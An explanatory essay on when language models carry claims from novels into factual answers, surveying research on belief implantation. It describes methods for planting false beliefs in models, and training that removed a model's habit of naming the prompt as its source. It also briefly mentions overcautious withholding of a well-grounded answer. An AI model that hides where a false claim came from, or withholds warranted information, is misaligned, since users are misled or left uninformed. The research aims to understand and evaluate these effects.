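A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large amount of text, which usually includes novels. People ask these models about history and medicine, so a model can repeat a claim that began in a novel when it answers a factual question.

Philosophers developed the rules for exporting claims from fiction for human readers, and nobody has established them as a standard for language models. But one can apply them to a model by asking whether the information available to it gave good reason to think that the author had followed the facts on that point.

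### Two ways for a story to reach an answer

Suppose a user pastes a chapter of Gore Vidal's *Lincoln* into a conversation and asks whether the real Lincoln took a laxative called Blue Mass. The chapter becomes part of the *prompt*, the text the model works from when it answers, so the model has Vidal's exact words. It may also have the title and the afterword in which Vidal lists what he invented. If the user pastes a single page with no title, the model is in much the same position as the woman who found *Wolf Hall* without its cover.

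The user may only want to know what happens in the novel. After a chapter about the conspirator David Herold, "What was Herold like as a boy?" could be about the character or the man. A correct answer about the character makes no claim about the real man, so anyone testing a model has to make clear which one they mean.

Suppose instead that the user pastes nothing, but the model was trained on *Lincoln*. During training, a program adjusts the model's numerical settings, called weights, so that the model predicts each passage better. After training, the model usually answers without access to the novel's text, although models can memorise long passages word for word. Developers often cut long texts into pieces, so the model may have processed the chapter without the title page or the afterword. Even if it retained the claim about Blue Mass, it may not have retained that the claim came from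 a novel.

### Four outcomes

Suppose the model's only evidence is the novel and its afterword, which are in the prompt. The background claim is that Lincoln took Blue Mass, and the plot claim is an episode from the early life that Vidal made up for Herold.

If the model presents the episode as history, its answer is false, and the afterword gave it good reason not to export the claim. If a historian found a letter showing that the real Herold did exactly what Vidal imagined, the same answer would be true, but the export would still be unwarranted. The model would be right only by luck, as Bob was when he believed that his boss had moved funds illegally.

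The model has much better reason to repeat the background claim that Lincoln took the laxative, since Vidal studied the sources and had other people check his facts. If the sources had misled every historian and Lincoln never took it, the claim would be false, but the model would still be justified in repeating it, because good evidence can support a false claim.

The model could also be too cautious and decline to say whether Lincoln took Blue Mass because its only source is a novel. It would then be withholding a claim that it had good reason to accept.

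The simplest test for leakage counts a factual answer as an error whenever it agrees with the story. The table compares the results of this test with those of the reader's norm.

| What the model does | True? | Export warranted? | Verdict if every transfer is an error | Verdict by the reader's norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats Herold's invented past | No | No | Error | Error |
| Repeats it, and it happens to be right | Yes | No | Error | Right answer, bad grounds |
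| Says that Lincoln took Blue Mass | Yes | Yes | Error | No error |
| Says so, but the historians were wrong | No | Yes | Error | False answer, good grounds |
| Declines to say whether he took it | No answer | It would have been | Correct | Too cautious |

The simple test gives the best score to a model that never uses anything from a novel. A test that checks only whether claims are true would grade the third row correctly, but it would count the lucky answer as a success and wouldn't distinguish the fourth row from the first.

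A false answer can do harm even when the model had good evidence for it, for example by leading someone to take the wrong dose of a medicine. But a developer who wants to know how a model will handle the next novel needs to know whether its answers depend on how good the reasons are for believing a claim, as well as how many of its answers were true.

A model can often report that a claim comes from a story, instead of repeating it as fact or refusing to use it. For example, it could answer that Lincoln takes Blue Mass in Vidal's novel and that a Lincoln scholar helped Vidal, and let the user judge whether the real Lincoln took it.

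### Stories in the prompt

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a story changes what a model internally treats as factual. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, yes-or-no questions with both possible answers and found a pattern in its internal activity that separated the true answers from the false ones. Then they put a conversation or story into the prompt and checked whether the pattern still sorted the answers correctly.

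Some conversations reversed it, including one in which an AI made increasingly strange claims about the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. Afterwards, the model's accuracy fell from 77.8 per cent to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general factual questions.

Stories had much less effect than the conversations. In these tests, a user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's reply contained one. The internal pattern hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model also called Gemma became conscious. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model adapts more when the prompt gives it a role to play than when the text is openly a story.

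This result is encouraging, but it comes from only two stories, both of them fantastical and plainly fictional. A realistic novel would be a harder test. Larger Gemma models also shifted more than smaller ones in the conversations, so a small effect may not stay small in bigger models.

The questions came in two sets. One covered general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the other covered things the particular story might change. This split shows whether a story affects answers only on its own subject or on everything, but it doesn't separate the story's background claims from its inventions, since both could fall into the second set. If the story about the sun had included a correct but obscure fact of solar physics, a model that picked it up would have learned from the story as a good reader does.

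Other tests leave out background claims. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) includes statements about fictional cities, fictional medicines and words from invented languages such as Dothraki. It classes them as neither true nor false, and its compilers screened out any terms that overlapped with the real world. This suits a study that needs statements with no real-world truth value, but a high score on such material would not show whether a model can learn from *Wolf Hall* that Cromwell's father was called Walter.

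A model can also go wrong by sticking to the facts when a question asks it to suppose something else. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tests models with premises that conflict with what they have learned, such as that Paris is not in France. To answer correctly, a model must set aside the fact that the premise replaces and still use the other facts it needs, much as a reader does when she fills in a story. In the experiments, GPT-4o and other models sometimes ignored the premise and sometimes followed the prompt blindly. Accepting the premise is correct here, and the model needs no warrant for it, because the model is only asked to suppose that it is true.

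Researchers sometimes want a model to learn invented facts. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) wrote web-like documents about fictional events, with accompanying questions and answers, to study how models memorise facts during training. In that study, an answer that matches the invented event shows that the model has learned the fact. A test of leakage could count the same answer as an error.

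Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, also wanted models to accept what they were given. They put false facts in a marked part of the prompt and counted a success only when the model acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. The original version of their main model, Qwen3-8B, almost never succeeded, because when it went along with a false fact it nearly always said where the fact came from. Naming the source was the better behaviour by the reader's norm, since it warned the user.

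Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt. Its success rate on simple questions about facts it had not trained on rose from 9 to 86 per cent. So training can give a model the habit of naming its source, and further training can largely remove that habit.

### A program that kept stories apart

In the 1990s, William Rapaport and Stuart Shapiro designed a program that stored the source of each claim. Their chapter "Cognition and Fiction" (1995) describes how a computational reader could represent fictional people and events in SNePS, a system that stores explicit propositions in a network and reasons about them with rules. An earlier workshop paper, *Representing fiction in SNePs*, had described the theory as not yet implemented, and the 1995 chapter presented an implementation.

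The program used a *story operator*, which works like the words "in the story", so it could record that Herold had a certain boyhood in Vidal's novel without recording that the real Herold did. Rapaport and Shapiro called the place for such propositions a story "space", and wrote rules that let some propositions "migrate" into it (import) and out of it (export).

A symbolic program of this kind has a great advantage over someone who saw *ER* years ago, because the label stays attached to the claim until a rule removes it. But someone still has to write the rules for which claims can leave the story space. If every claim consistent with the program's other beliefs could leave, the program would accept most of Herold's boyhood as fact, since little is known about the real one.Rejecting every claim would also prevent it from learning about Blue Mass.

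Even a correct label may not establish what is true in the story at a given point. *Towards Representing What Readers of Fiction Believe* (Klassen, Levesque and McIlraith) proposes a formal "literary logic" for what readers expect as they read. For example, a mystery reader may expect the author to mislead her about who is guilty before revealing the answer. A program that exported claims chapter by chapter would have to allow for such misdirection.

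### Training on claims marked as false

Modern language models do not store each claim in a labelled space, so we need experiments to find out whether a label affects what they learn. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that it often has surprisingly little effect. They made up claims that models normally reject, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook.

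For each of six claims, the researchers generated a varied set of documents that presented it as true. They then added several sentences before and after each document, saying that the content was false and that nobody should believe it. They *fine-tuned* a separate copy of a model for each claim, meaning they continued its training on these documents. They then asked each copy 50 questions about its claim, including some designed to reveal whether it was merely repeating a phrase.

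The main model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The table gives the average share of its answers that agreed with the false claims.

| What the model received | Answers agreeing with the claim |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Documents with warnings, in the prompt | 15.3% |
| Documents with warnings, in training | 88.6% |
| The same documents without warnings, in training | 92.4% |

The warnings worked fairly well when the documents were in the model's context, but made almost no difference when the model was trained on them. Adding a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim did not prevent the effect. The effect also appeared in the other models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

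In a further experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Mayne and colleagues replaced the warnings with four other kinds of qualification, one of which labelled the claims as fiction. Agreement with the claims rose from 12 per cent to above 97 per cent with all four.

Two changes to the documents helped. When the warnings also gave the true version of events, such as who won the race, agreement fell to 39.9 per cent. When new documents put the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", agreement fell to zero for one claim and 7 per cent for another. This is a problem for learning from novels, because a novel is labelled as fiction on its cover but its sentences read as if they were true.

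Mayne and colleagues argue that training favours solutions in which the model treats the claim as true. To test this, they trained a model to fit the documents while denying in conversation that Mount Vesuvius had erupted in 2015. When they stopped rewarding the denials but kept training on the same documents, the model soon began to assert the eruption again. They do not explain why training has this tendency.

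By the reader's norm, the errors in this experiment belong in the first row of the table of outcomes, because the answers were false and anyone who had read the documents had been told so. But a model that ignores the label would learn a true claim from a labelled document just as readily. Unless other texts supported that claim, the model's answer would be right only by luck.

The experiment doesn't show that models should learn nothing from text marked as fiction. The labels on these documents applied to the claim itself, whereas the word "novel" on the cover of *Lincoln* doesn't show which claims Vidal invented. A model that learned to reject every claim in a novel would correctly reject the one about Herold, but it would also wrongly reject the one about Blue Mass.

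Mayne and colleagues also did not train a model on novels. They used many documents about a single claim, whereas a claim in a novel may appear once among billions of other sentences. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) also suggests that fiction makes only a modest difference to some of what models learn. The study trained versions of BERT, an early language model, with and without fiction, and they guessed hidden words in Wikipedia articles about equally well, at 63 and 65 per cent. But predicting words in an encyclopaedia is a different task from answering questions about what novels say.

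Models can also often tell famous fictional things from real ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether fictional items such as Hogwarts were real or fictional, and asked the same about real places and people. The original model separated the two groups well. Many texts discuss Harry Potter as fiction, which probably helped, but few would do the same for an invented street in an obscure thriller. Versions of the model trained on documents that treat a single false fact as true lost much of this ability.

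A reader would also want to know whether a source was reliable. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) varied whether the people and institutions in their training documents were real and respected, fictional, or absent. This made no difference to how firmly the model, Llama 3.3 70B, came to hold the false claims. They mention earlier work suggesting that models can learn to trust more reliable sources, so the question isn't settled.

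A claim's initial plausibility did matter. The model came to defend the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane more firmly than the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Judging claims by their plausibility gives a model some protection against believing in dragons, but little against believing a realistic novelist's inventions, which are meant to be plausible.

### Searching the web

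Chatbots that search the web can pull documents they never trained on into a prompt. A recent hoax shows that labels marking a document as fiction can fail there too. Researchers invented an eye condition called bixonimania and posted fake papers about it. According to Mind Matters, which relays a report in *Nature*, the papers included thanks to a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" and an explicit statement that they were made up. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that Microsoft's Copilot still called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024, and that Google's Gemini blamed it on blue light.

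The chatbots began repeating the invention within weeks, which is quick for a new round of training, so some of them probably found it by searching. A chatbot that retrieved a whole paper also retrieved the warning, so its answer was unwarranted. One that retrieved only a summary had less reason for doubt, but a medical condition supported by one or two obscure papers still called for caution.

### Where the comparison with readers strains

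A reader may forget that a claim came from a novel, but she usually knew the source when she read it. A language model may have trained on a passage with nothing to identify its source, so it may never have had that information. If someone asks where a claim came from, the model may give a plausible title that had nothing to do with its answer.

This makes the reader's norm hard to apply, because the norm depends on what a particular belief rests on. A researcher can change a story in the prompt and see whether the answer changes. But if the model learned a claim in training, its answer may reflect thousands of passages, and nobody can easily remove one novel and retrain the model to find out what it contributed.

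Other passages in a model's training data may justify a claim that also appears in a story. If a model gives Walter as the name of Thomas Cromwell's father, its answer matches *Wolf Hall*, but it has probably also trained on biographies and encyclopaedia articles that give the same name. So a match with a story isn't enough to show that the claim came from it, let alone that the model made a mistake.

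An error that appears in only one novel is better evidence of leakage. Even then, websites may have copied the error from the novel without crediting it, and a model trained on ten of them may seem to have ten sources when it has one. People can also mistake copies for independent sources, but a historian can trace the copies back to the novel, while a model's weights do not record who copied whom.

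A researcher could avoid some of these problems by asking questions that a model cannot answer correctly without the story. She could use the same realistic passage in two separate prompts, one with a note saying that the author had checked the medical details and the other with a note saying that he had made them up. The passage would contain a true medical detail, a false one and an invented conversation. A model that followed the reader's norm would rely on both medical details after the first note and neither after the second, and would never report the conversation as history. It would therefore give one false answer after the first note, which the researcher should not count as a failure to judge the source.
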